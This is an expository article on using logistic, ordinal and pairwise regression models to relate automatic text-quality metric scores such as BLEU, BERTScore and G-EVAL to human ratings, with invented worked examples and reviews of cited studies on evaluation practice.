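# Logistic regression for relating automatic metric scores to human quality ratings

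## Metrics, human ratings and the logistic model

Logistic regression estimates how the probability of a yes/no outcome changes with one or more measured quantities. It is commonly used in medicine. For example, *Analysis of Haematological Parameters as Predictors of Malaria Infection* relates blood measurements to whether a patient has malaria. In research on machine-generated text, the outcome is a person's verdict on a text, such as whether a summary is acceptable. The measured quantity is the score from an automatic metric, a procedure that rates the quality of a text without a human reader. The fitted model then estimates the probability that a person would accept a text with a given score.

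Researchers built automatic metrics because paying people to read texts is slow and expensive. According to *AutoMetrics* (2025), one inventory of published evaluations lists 283 metrics in 34 families. A metric is useful only if its scores track people's judgments of the texts, so someone still has to collect human ratings at least once to check this.

Fewer papers now do so. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG is natural language generation), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text generation. The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share with automatic metrics stayed near 95%. The share that used a language model to judge the texts rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The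 extraction makes some mistakes. On 110 papers that people also annotated, it agreed with them 90% of the time about whether there was a human evaluation. Errors of that size affect the estimated shares more than the trend, unless they became more or less frequent over the six years. Most relevant here, only 254 of the 679 papers that used a language model as judge compared its judgments with human ones.

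### Three kinds of metric

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics by whether they base their scores on word overlap, similarity of meaning, or a language model's judgment.

Word-overlap metrics compare a machine's text with a reference written by a person. The best known is BLEU, the usual metric for machine translation. It computes the share of the text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, matching each reference n-gram at most once. It typically does this for n from 1 to 4, takes the geometric mean of the shares and lowers the result if the text is very short. ROUGE is the counterpart for summaries. Its measures, set out in *ROUGE* (2004), count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with human ones. The basic version, ROUGE-n, reverses BLEU's comparison by computing the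 share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the summary.

Metrics that count matching words can score an unrelated sentence above a correct paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example in *BERTScore*. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", though only the latter means the same thing.

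Zhang and colleagues' own metric, BERTScore, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network, BERT or a relative of it, turns each word or word piece into an embedding, a vector of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore matches each word in the reference to the most similar word in the candidate text, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages these similarities to get the recall. Matching each candidate word to its most similar reference word in the same way gives the precision, and the final score combines the two. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the scores fall in a much narrower range. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, which replaces a score R with (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences. Rescaling leaves the ranking of texts unchanged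 but changes the meaning of a one-point difference in the score, which affects how to interpret an odds ratio.

The remaining family consists of language models that receive a text, a description of the task and a criterion, and return a grade. An early example is *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), whose prompt defines a quality such as coherence and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The model first writes a list of evaluation steps, which are then included in the prompt for grading each text. When the model's grades were used directly, one number, often 3, tended to dominate, and many texts tied because the grades were whole numbers. *G-EVAL* gets around both problems by weighting each possible grade by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model puts probability 0.6 on a 3 and 0.4 on a 4, the text scores 3.4. Much of the attraction is that no reference text is necessary. A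 section below covers how well such judges agree with people.

### Three forms of human judgement, and the data they produce

Human ratings also take several forms. Some are yes-or-no labels, as in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), where the human label records whether a text is "slop", the popular word for low-quality machine writing. Others place the text on an ordered scale, often from 1 to 5. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) used a six-point scale and asked three crowdworkers to rate each sentence for informativeness, naturalness and quality. Raters may also compare two texts. Liu and colleagues used a collection in which annotators compared a freelance writer's summary of a news article with one by the language model GPT-3.5, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good.

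For a regression, the natural layout is a table with one row per rating. The following rows are invented.

| Row | Article | System | Rater | Words | Metric score | Accept? (1 = yes) | Rating, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Ana | 62 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | A | Ben | 62 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | B | Ana | 48 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | B | Ben | 48 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | A | Ana | 55 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
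| 6 | 2 | A | Cem | 55 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

"System" means the program that produced the text. If raters choose between two texts, the table instead needs one row per pair, with both metric scores. The binary model in this section uses the "Accept?" column. Ratings on a scale need the proportional odds model, an extension of the binary model.

In rows 3 and 4, Ana and Ben disagree about the same summary. Raters in real data disagree as much, or more. Novikova and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with an intra-class correlation, which equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, and got 0.45. For the paired summaries that Liu and colleagues used, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, barely above the 0 expected by chance. No metric can predict verdicts on which people split at random, so noise in the human ratings limits how well any metric can do.

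### Correlation, the usual check

Researchers normally validate a metric by correlating its scores with human scores. Three coefficients are common. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's rho applies the same calculation to ranks. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of texts that the metric and the humans rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders.

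The choice of correlation coefficient matters less than how the evaluation data are handled. Human evaluation data usually come as a grid, with several systems each producing an output for the same inputs. For example, SummEval, a standard collection of human ratings, covers 16 summarisation systems and 100 news articles. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways of handling such a grid.

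- Global: treat all 1,600 summaries as one list and compute a single correlation.
- Input level: for each article, correlate across the 16 systems, then average the 100 results.
- Item level: for each system, correlate across the 100 articles, then average the 16 results.
- System level: average each system's scores first, then correlate the 16 averages.

With three coefficients this makes twelve measures. On SummEval, any two of them ranked 32 metrics differently, and the rankings differed more when the grouping differed. Gao and colleagues found that global grouping with Pearson's r separated metrics most sharply and ranked them most consistently across two halves of the data. This supports the measure's stability, but it may not suit a particular user's question, because it mixes differences between systems with differences between texts from the same system.

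A metric can correlate almost perfectly with human ratings when scores are grouped by system and still predict the ratings of individual texts poorly. Zhang and colleagues report a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.970 for BLEU on Czech-to-English translation, computed over five systems. Novikova and colleagues, working sentence by sentence on short restaurant and hotel descriptions, found that none of 21 metrics reached even a moderate correlation across datasets, systems and criteria. The tasks differ, so grouping does not explain the whole gap, but Novikova and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own study, where the metrics looked promising on system averages but not on individual sentences.

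Oliva and colleagues tabulated the original validations of well-known metrics. All the papers reported good correlations, but they used different tasks, datasets, correlation coefficients and levels of grouping, so the results cannot be used to rank the metrics.

### What regression adds

For one system in the study by Novikova and colleagues, BLEU-1 had the strongest correlation with informativeness ratings of any word-overlap metric, at a Spearman coefficient of 0.30, but the number of words per sentence reached 0.33. A longer description has room for more of the required facts and also avoids BLEU's brevity penalty, so length may account for part of BLEU's correlation. A regression can include both and estimate whether, among texts of the same length, a higher BLEU score goes with a better rating. On the other datasets in that study, the correlation with length was 0.18 at most, so controlling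 for length would matter in some analyses and hardly at all in others.

Differences between systems can mislead in the same way. Suppose system A's texts all score between 0.65 and 0.75 and people accept 80% of them, while system B's all score between 0.35 and 0.45 and people accept 40%. Suppose also that within each system the score has no relation to the verdict. The pooled data show a clear positive correlation between score and acceptance, but a regression with a term for the system gives the metric a slope of zero. The metric can identify the better system but not the better of two texts from the same system.

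Yang and colleagues make this kind of adjustment with papers in place of texts. They modelled whether a paper has a human evaluation, using year, task, conference and the use of a language-model judge as predictors. With the other predictors held fixed, papers with a language-model judge were 1.28 times as likely to have a human evaluation as papers without one, even though human evaluation declined overall in the years when such judges spread. (Their method, modified Poisson regression, gives ratios of probabilities, whereas logistic regression gives ratios of odds.) They conclude that the judges are not a substitute for people. This goes a little far, because a comparison within years cannot rule out that the arrival of cheap judges made everyone less willing to hire raters. But the adjusted result also counts against the simple reading of the two trends, that judges replaced human evaluation.

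Logistic regression can also use several metrics at once. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* fits logistic regressions that predict the human labels from a set of standardised automatic metrics. Combining metrics creates new problems when they are similar to one another.

A logistic model also predicts a probability, so a newspaper that wants to publish machine summaries can use it to estimate how many of those above a given score its editors would accept. Correlations with human ratings can rank metrics but don't provide this estimate. On SummEval, G-EVAL with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, against 0.225 for BERTScore and 0.192 for ROUGE-1.

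### Odds, log odds and the logistic curve

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If people accept 80% of texts, the odds of acceptance are 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 50% the odds are 1, and at 20% they are 0.25. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: 1.39, 0 and −1.39 in these three cases. A straight line fitted directly to probabilities would sooner or later run below 0 or above 1. Log odds have no such limits, and so the logistic model puts its straight line there:

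log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βs

Here p is the probability that a rater accepts the text, s is the metric score, α is the intercept and β is the slope. Solving for p gives the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βs))

Further predictors, such as length or a system indicator, enter as further terms next to βs.

Take an invented metric that runs from 0 to 1, and suppose that the true relation is α = −3 and β = 6.

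| Metric score s | Log odds, −3 + 6s | Odds | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 86% |

The curve crosses 50% at s = 0.5, where −3 + 6s equals zero, and the slope of 6 determines how steeply it rises there. The outcome is uncertain even at the ends of the scale, with an acceptance rate of 5% at s = 0 and 95% at s = 1.

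A step of 0.1 in the score always multiplies the odds by the same factor, called the odds ratio. Here the step adds 0.6 to the log odds, so the odds ratio is e^0.6, or about 1.82. The change in probability depends on the starting score. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of acceptance by about 15 percentage points, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by about 6.

### Fitting the curve, and how far to trust the fit

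In practice, α and β are unknown, and software estimates them from the ratings by maximum likelihood. It finds the pair of values that makes the observed verdicts most probable. For the six invented ratings above, the model with −3 + 6s gives a probability of 0.65 to each acceptance at 0.6 (rows 1 and 2), 0.65 to the rejection at 0.4 (row 3), 0.35 to the acceptance at 0.4 (row 4), and 0.5 to each of rows 5 and 6. The product of these six probabilities, about 0.024, is the likelihood of α = −3 and β = 6. The likelihood is highest, about 0.040, at α = −5.6 and β = 12.9.

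The true slope in this example is 6, but the estimate from the six ratings is more than twice as large. The standard error estimates how much sampling error would make the estimated slope vary if the study were repeated with new data. For the six ratings it is 13.1, which is larger than the estimated slope. With 600 independent ratings spread evenly over the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it would be about 1.05.

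A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The six ratings give an interval from about −13 to 39, which is compatible with both an excellent metric and one that ranks texts backwards. If 600 ratings gave an estimate of 6, the interval would run from about 4 to 8. For ratios, "no difference" is 1 instead of 0. In Yang and colleagues' regression, the ratio for 2025 against 2020 is 0.86, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.00. They count this decline as significant, but the interval's upper end rounds to 1, and the decline is much less secure than the finding that papers on machine translation are about half as likely as others to include a human evaluation (0.49, from 0.42 to 0.56).

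The p-value is the probability that the test statistic, here the estimate divided by its standard error, would be at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true slope had an assumed value, usually zero, and all the model's other assumptions were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that these other assumptions matter too. A small p-value indicates that something in the whole set of assumptions fits the data badly, and the slope of zero is only one candidate. Maximum likelihood, as usually described, also assumes that observations are independent; *%svy_logistic_regression*, which describes software for survey data, gives this standard account. The six rows violate that assumption because Ana supplied three of them and each text occurs twice. Remedies are covered later, with the problem of repeated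 texts and raters.

For the six ratings, treated as independent, the p-value is 0.32. This is not the probability that the metric has no relation to acceptance, though it is commonly misread that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found errors of this sort in every group, including researchers and people who teach statistics. In the invented world the metric works quite well, but six ratings are too few to detect this, so the p-value is not evidence that the metric does not work.

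## Modelling ratings on a scale and choices between two texts

With small changes, the binary model can also handle ratings on a scale and choices between two texts.

### From a hidden quality to a grade

The statistician Peter McCullagh set out the proportional odds model, the standard model for ordered ratings, in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (1980). Its usual derivation starts from a quantity that nobody observes. Suppose that a rater who reads a text forms an impression of its quality, q, which can take any value on a continuous line. Part of the impression goes along with the metric score x, and the rest is noise:

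q = βx + ε

The noise ε covers everything the metric misses, such as the rater's taste and unmeasured merits of the text. The rater can report only a grade from 1 to 5, not q itself, so the model cuts the line at four thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄. An impression below τ₁ produces a 1, an impression between τ₁ and τ₂ a 2, and so on up to a 5 for anything above τ₄.

A rating of k or lower means that q did not get past τₖ, so

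P(rating ≤ k) = P(βx + ε ≤ τₖ) = P(ε ≤ τₖ − βx)

If ε follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, this probability is the same S-shaped function as in the binary model:

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τₖ − βx))

The log odds of a rating of k or lower are then τₖ − βx. The probability of grade k is P(rating ≤ k) − P(rating ≤ k − 1). With two grades there is a single threshold, and the formula becomes the binary model with α = −τ.

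Some researchers assume normal noise instead of logistic noise, which gives the ordered probit model. Its slopes are smaller than the logistic model's by a factor of about 1.7, mainly because standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 1 for standard normal noise. The two models give nearly the same probabilities, but only the logistic one yields odds ratios.

With thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5 and a slope of 0.7 per standard deviation of the metric, a text with an average score (x = 0) has log odds of 1 of being rated 3 or lower. That is a probability of 73%, which leaves 27% for a 4 or 5. For a text scoring one standard deviation higher, the log odds are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the probability of a 3 or lower drops to 57% and that of a 4 or 5 rises to 43%. The whole distribution shifts as follows (rows may not add up exactly because of rounding).

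| Metric score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SD below average | 21% | 34% | 30% | 12% | 4% | 15% |
| Average | 12% | 26% | 35% | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| One SD above average | 6% | 17% | 34% | 28% | 14% | 43% |

The share of 3s hardly changes between the last two rows, because about as many texts move up into that grade as move up out of it. A positive slope therefore means that the lowest grade becomes less common and the highest more common as the metric score rises, while the share of any grade in between can rise or fall.

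The minus sign in front of βx makes a positive slope mean better ratings, but not all software uses it. The R package ordinal fits τₖ − βx, while SAS's logistic regression procedure fits τₖ + βx by default. On the same data, a slope of 0.7 in R would be −0.7 in SAS, and the odds ratio would be 0.50 instead of 2.01. An analyst who misses this will report that higher metric scores predict worse ratings when they predict better ones. Comparing the average ratings of high-scoring and low-scoring texts shows which direction is correct.

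### One slope for every cut

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, a guide to ordinal regression for researchers in human-computer interaction, advise readers to ask whether they believe in the hidden impression before using such a model. The formula also works without it, because it is equivalent to four binary logistic regressions, one for each place to cut the scale (1 against 2–5, 1–2 against 3–5, and so on). Each regression has its own threshold, but all four share the slope β, which is called the proportional odds assumption. In the example, this means that an increase of one standard deviation in the metric score doubles the odds of getting at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5.

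A metric can easily violate the proportional odds assumption. For example, a word-overlap score might separate garbled texts, which people rate 1, from better ones, but not help distinguish a 4 from a 5. The odds ratio would then be large at the lowest cut and close to 1 at the highest, so a single fitted value would not describe either end of the scale.

Two invented data sets in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) show how much the odds ratio can differ from cut to cut. In each, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad, in five steps from "never" to "always", and the students' average is higher. The odds ratios below, calculated from the published percentages, compare students with Marines at each cut.

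| Cut | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| More often than "never" | 1.71 | 12.67 |
| More often than "rarely" | 1.83 | 5.97 |
| More often than "sometimes" | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| "Always" | 2.25 | 0.58 |

A single odds ratio of about 1.9 summarises the first data set well. In the second, many Marines are never sad and many are always sad, so students have higher odds of a sadder answer than Marines at three cuts and lower odds at the fourth, which a single ratio would not show.

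The simplest check of proportional odds for a metric is a plot. The analyst sorts the texts into, for example, five groups by metric score, computes the log odds of passing each cut within each group, and draws one line per cut. If the assumption holds, the four lines are parallel. The analyst can also fit the four binary regressions separately and plot their slopes with confidence intervals. The Brant test formally checks whether these slopes differ by more than sampling error would explain. Few people seem to check the assumption. *Order Matters*, a paper on ordinal data in political science, notes that researchers there almost never test it, and Williams (2008), in *Ordinal regression models*, warns that it often does not hold.

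In large samples, the test rejects the assumption over differences too small to matter. Suppose the true slope is 0.65 for the cut at "3 or better" and 0.75 for the cut at "4 or better". For a text one standard deviation above average, replacing 0.75 with a common slope of 0.70 changes the predicted chance of a 4 or 5 from 44% to 43%. With 500 independent ratings, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is about 0.10, so a difference of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.32. With 5,000 ratings, the standard error falls to about 0.03, and the p-value for the same difference falls to about 0.0015. In small samples, the test can miss a serious violation. The plotted slopes are a better guide than the p-value in both cases.

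### When the slopes differ

One remedy is a partial proportional odds model, in which chosen predictors get a separate slope at each cut while the rest keep a common one. An analyst could free the metric's slope and hold the slope for text length constant. This adds parameters and allows the lines for different cuts to cross. Suppose that the log odds of a 2 or lower are −0.5 − 0.4x and the log odds of a 3 or lower are 1 − 0.9x. The lines meet at x = 3. For any text whose metric score is more than three standard deviations above average, the model makes "2 or lower" more likely than "3 or lower", which gives the grade 3 a negative probability. This does little harm if no text scores that high, but the model cannot be right in general.

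Williams also recommends models that let the spread of the noise depend on the predictors. If raters agree about high-scoring texts and disagree about low-scoring ones, the odds ratios will differ between cuts even though the metric shifts the hidden impression evenly. Modelling the spread adds only one parameter per predictor.

Other models compare different sets of grades. The continuation-ratio model, also called the sequential model, compares each grade with all higher ones:

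log(P(rating = k) / P(rating > k)) = τₖ − βx

The sequential model suits grades that people reach step by step. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) illustrate it with the length of marriages that ended in divorce, since a couple can divorce in the seventh year only if they stayed married through the first six. Rating guidelines sometimes work this way, for example when a text must be grammatical to score above 2 and faithful to its source to score above 3. The thresholds in this model need not be in ascending order, because each belongs to a separate step.

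The adjacent-category model compares each grade only with the next one up:

log(P(rating = k) / P(rating = k + 1)) = τₖ − βx

In this model, an increase of one standard deviation in the metric multiplies the odds of a 5 rather than a 4 by e^β, and the odds of a 5 rather than a 1 by e^(4β), because the slope applies at each of the four steps. Bürkner and Vuorre find it hard to think of a mental process that would produce ratings in this way and regard the model as a mathematical convenience, though large school assessments such as PISA use it. In their usual form, both models also assume one slope across the whole scale, so switching to either does not by itself deal with a metric that works only at one end.

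### What a yes/no cut throws away

Many analysts avoid all this by collapsing the scale, for instance into "good" (4 and 5) and "not good" (everything else). If proportional odds holds, the binary regression estimates the same slope, 0.7 in the example, but from less information, and the size of the loss depends on where the cut falls. For a metric with a weak effect, the information about the slope per independent rating is (1 − Σπₖ³)/3 on the full scale, where πₖ is the share of ratings with grade k. After a cut it is p(1 − p), where p is the share above the cut. The shares in the "average" row of the example give the following values.

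| Analysis | Information kept | Ratings needed to match 600 on the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| All five grades | 100% | 600 |
| 3 or better | 76% | about 790 |
| 4 or better | 63% | about 950 |
| 2 or better | 34% | about 1,770 |
| 5 only | 23% | about 2,650 |

With 600 ratings, the standard error of the slope is 0.073 when the model uses the full scale and 0.092 when the ratings are reduced to "4 or better" versus "below 4". A five-point scale can be cut in four places, and an analyst who tries them all and reports the smallest p-value will find false effects more often than that p-value suggests.

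Collapsing the ratings into two categories makes sense when the practical decision depends on a single cut and proportional odds fails. A newspaper that publishes only summaries rated 4 or higher does not need a slope that averages over the other cuts. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, similarly allow for yes/no questions at the design stage, since these are cheap to ask and may be enough if the differences between systems are large. If the differences turn out to be small, however, the researchers will have paid for data they cannot use.

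### The dispute over treating ratings as numbers

A more common shortcut is to treat the grades 1 to 5 as ordinary numbers, average them and fit a linear regression. This assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data used such a model. They showed that the practice can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversals, in which the group with the higher underlying mean gets the lower average rating. They found no sure way to detect these errors from within the linear model, and recommend ordered probit models.

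A system whose texts are better on average can still get a lower mean rating. In an invented example, the thresholds for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a harsh scale are impressions of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Impressions of system A's texts are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of system B's texts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. System A's mean rating is 1.33 and system B's is 1.87, because system B's more variable texts get high ratings more often, while its worst texts still get a 1.

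The ordinary proportional odds model would also put B ahead in this example, because it assumes that both systems have the same spread. Only a model that estimates the spreads separately can recover the order of the hidden means. Whether B's lead is an error is debatable, because B has the larger share of ratings above every cut and no rater reported the mean of the hidden impression.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, describe how rounding ratings to whole grades can reverse the order of two systems, which no choice of regression can repair. Suppose a rater values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole grade. If every text from system X is worth 3.0, they all get a 3. If half the texts from system Y are worth 3.1 and half 2.7, Y is worth only 2.9 on average, but its ratings are 4s and 3s, which average 3.5. Such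 reversals can occur only when the systems are less than one grade apart, but the paper points out that this is common because new systems tend to be small improvements on old ones. It advises collecting ratings on a continuous scale. It also cites a survey of papers on text generation in which 31 of the 38 that used Likert scales, the usual agree–disagree kind, treated the grades as evenly spaced, and only one gave a reason.

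Howcroft and Rieser tested how the choice of model affects evaluations of generated text. They fitted ordered probit models to six sets of human ratings, including the restaurant descriptions that Novikova and colleagues collected, to find realistic thresholds and levels of variation between raters and between texts. They then simulated experiments that compared two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. They fitted a linear and an ordinal model to each simulated experiment, both with random deviations for raters and texts, and counted how often each model detected the difference between the systems. The ordinal model always detected it more often, especially when the difference was small and the ratings noisy. With 50 texts it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

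These results favour the ordinal model, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The simulated ratings came from an ordered probit model, the same kind of model that performed better. All the simulated differences were larger than zero, so the reported comparison measures missed effects but not false alarms. The twofold gap also looks too large to come from uneven grades alone. By the same calculation as for the collapsed scales, a linear analysis of the worked example keeps 98% of the information in the full scale, because its thresholds are evenly spaced and few ratings are at the ends. If 70% of the ratings were 5s, 20% were 4s and the other 10% were lower, it would still keep about 81%. The calculation ignores differences between raters, which were large in the simulations and may account for some of the gap. The software may also account for some of it, since the linear models' p-values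 included a correction for small samples and the ordinal models' p-values were used as the package reported them.

Syiem and Velloso randomly sampled 100 papers from the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and kept the 94 that analysed ordinal data. Of 527 statistical tests, 319 assumed that the grades were evenly spaced numbers. These included 154 non-parametric tests, which many researchers consider safe for ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, begins by subtracting one rating from another. Only 10 analyses in the sample used a model of the proportional odds type.

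To show that the choice matters, Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study in which 102 people learned a puzzle in virtual reality under one of four conditions. The original analysis of variance had found no effect of condition on any of nine workload ratings. Using ordinal models, Syiem and Velloso found that one condition differed significantly from the reference condition in physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine ratings with three comparisons each make 27 tests, and about 1.35 of them would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no condition had any effect. The original analysis also tested something different, which was whether the four conditions differed at all. Syiem and Velloso describe the difference between the two sets of confidence intervals for physical demand as minor.

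### The case for the linear model

Defenders of linear models accept that ratings are ordinal but argue that linear and ordinal models usually give the same results. In the worked example, the expected rating at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations of the metric is 2.04, 2.43, 2.85, 3.27 and 3.69. These points lie almost on a straight line, and a linear model would summarise them as an increase of about 0.4 grades per standard deviation, which is easier to explain than an odds ratio.

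Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, fitted both linear and ordinal models to the same data. They asked 216 viewers, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate captions on clips from live television from 1 to 7. The captions were either the broadcaster's own or the output of speech recognition, and either in step with the sound or delayed, which gave 4,832 rated clips. They used three linear models to relate the ratings to caption source, delay and the viewer's hearing status, then refitted all three as ordinal models. The two kinds of model led to the same conclusion at the 5% level for 12 of the 13 effects tested. The exception was a three-way interaction (whether the extra harm that delay does to broadcast captions depends on the viewer's hearing), whose p-value was 0.056 in the linear model and 0.018 in the ordinal one.

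A shift from 0.056 to 0.018 is a modest change in the evidence, though it would change what many papers report. For the other 12 effects, the ordinal model's F statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was somewhat smaller than the linear model's (547 against 624 for delay, for example). The conditions favoured the linear model, because the sample was large, most of the effects were strong, and no condition had more than 21% of its quality ratings at either end of the scale. The two models' conclusions still agreed for ratings of how well viewers understood the content, where up to 37% were at the top.

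The same study compared the ratings with three caption metrics, and here the terms in the model matter more than its form. One metric was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Across the 70 clips without delay, its correlation with the average rating was −0.69 for broadcast captions and −0.39 for speech recognition. The other two metrics, which weight errors by their importance, showed the same drop. Speech recognition made far fewer word errors (17% against 34% on average), yet viewers rated the two sources almost equally, at 5.20 and 5.09.

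A linear or ordinal model that predicts ratings from word error rate alone would therefore be misleading. It needs a term for the source and another that lets the slope differ between sources. Some of the drop in correlation may come from the narrower range of error rates in speech recognition (a standard deviation of 12.7 against 18.0). Correlations shrink when scores vary less, but regression slopes need not, so a regression could help to show whether the metric works less well there or its scores only vary less.

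The linear and ordinal models will mostly agree on a metric's slope when ratings spread over the middle of the scale. The ordinal model has an advantage when ratings pile up at one end. It is necessary for questions about a particular grade, because a predicted average of 3.3 doesn't show how many readers would give the text a 5.

### Choices between two texts

When raters choose between texts A and B, the hidden impressions work in the same way. Let the impression of each text be its metric score s times a slope, plus noise, plus a quantity c that is the same for both texts:

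q(A) = βs(A) + c + ε(A)
q(B) = βs(B) + c + ε(B)

The rater prefers A if q(A) is larger. In the difference q(A) − q(B), the term c cancels. It can stand for the difficulty of the article or for the rater's general leniency, so neither affects the choice. If the difference between the two noise terms follows the standard logistic distribution, the result is

log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = β(s(A) − s(B))

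A choice between two texts, A and B, can be modelled with an ordinary binary logistic regression that has one row per pair and the difference in metric scores as the predictor. Suppose the slope is 4, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. The log odds of preferring A are 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the odds are 2.2 to 1 and the probability is 69%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Other predictors, such as length, also enter as differences.

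The model has no intercept, because when the scores are equal there is no reason to favour the text labelled A. If A is always the text the rater saw first, however, an intercept is useful because it estimates how much raters favour the first text.

Some studies let raters call the texts equally good. "B is better", "equal" and "A is better" are three ordered grades, so the proportional odds model applies to the difference in scores, with two thresholds symmetric around zero. For the same pair of texts, thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 give probabilities of 57% for A, 21% for a tie and 21% for B.

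Yeh, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics*, used this regression to build a metric for software that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. In 7,032 comparisons, raters chose which of two results captured the style better. The predictors were the differences between the two images on up to five statistical measures of how closely each matched the painting. The fitted weights turn each image's measurements into a score, and the difference between two scores predicts the choice. The model predicted 85.6% of choices on held-out data with one measure and 87.3% with three.

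Yeh and colleagues rejected any model that gave a measure a negative weight, because a closer match should never lower an image's score. This rule did not reduce accuracy in predicting choices about style. When people chose which image better preserved the photograph's content, the best model that met the rule predicted 69.4% of choices, while a model that broke it predicted 76.7%. The rule makes the score easier to defend as a measure of quality, but for content it excluded information that helped predict people's choices.

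### The link to Bradley and Terry

The pairwise regression is a restricted form of a much older model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item i a strength aᵢ and sets

P(i preferred to j) = aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ)

Writing each strength as e^θ turns this into a logistic function of a difference:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The pairwise metric model is the special case of the Bradley–Terry model in which θᵢ = βsᵢ. It requires each item's strength to be proportional to its metric score, whereas the general model estimates the strengths from the choices without that constraint.

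An analyst can therefore test a metric directly by fitting free strengths and then measuring how much worse the predictions become when βs replaces them. If they become much worse, raters agree on something that the metric misses. The test works well for comparing a dozen systems with thousands of choices between them. Individual texts usually appear in too few comparisons to estimate a separate strength for each, so the metric model may be the only practical choice for them.

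*Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (Langerman, Huang et al., 2025) applied the Bradley–Terry model to wireframes of houses. Eighteen people compared the wireframes in pairs, and most of them made around 3,500 comparisons each. The researchers made some of the wireframes by deliberately damaging correct ones. A wireframe with a few wrong edges added had a fitted strength θ of 2.55, and one with a few parts deleted had 1.50. The difference of 1.05 means that raters would prefer the wireframe with extra edges about 74% of the time. This fits the researchers' separate finding that metrics of recall (how much of the true structure is present) matched raters' preferences better than metrics of precision (how much of what is present is true).

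Giving each item a single strength assumes that raters want roughly the same thing. Langerman and colleagues found two groups of raters, one that cared more about corners and one that cared more about edges, and no single metric was the best match for both groups. Letting the metric's slope differ between groups in a pairwise regression would show such a split.

Choices also don't show how much better the preferred text is. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe a system that wins more than half of its comparisons but occasionally fails catastrophically. A chatbot that beats its rival in 90% of pairs and insults the user in the other 10% would score well above its rival in a Bradley–Terry model, though few companies would choose it. A model fitted only to choices also can't estimate whether either text is good enough to use, because two excellent texts and two useless ones get the same prediction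 if their scores differ by the same amount.

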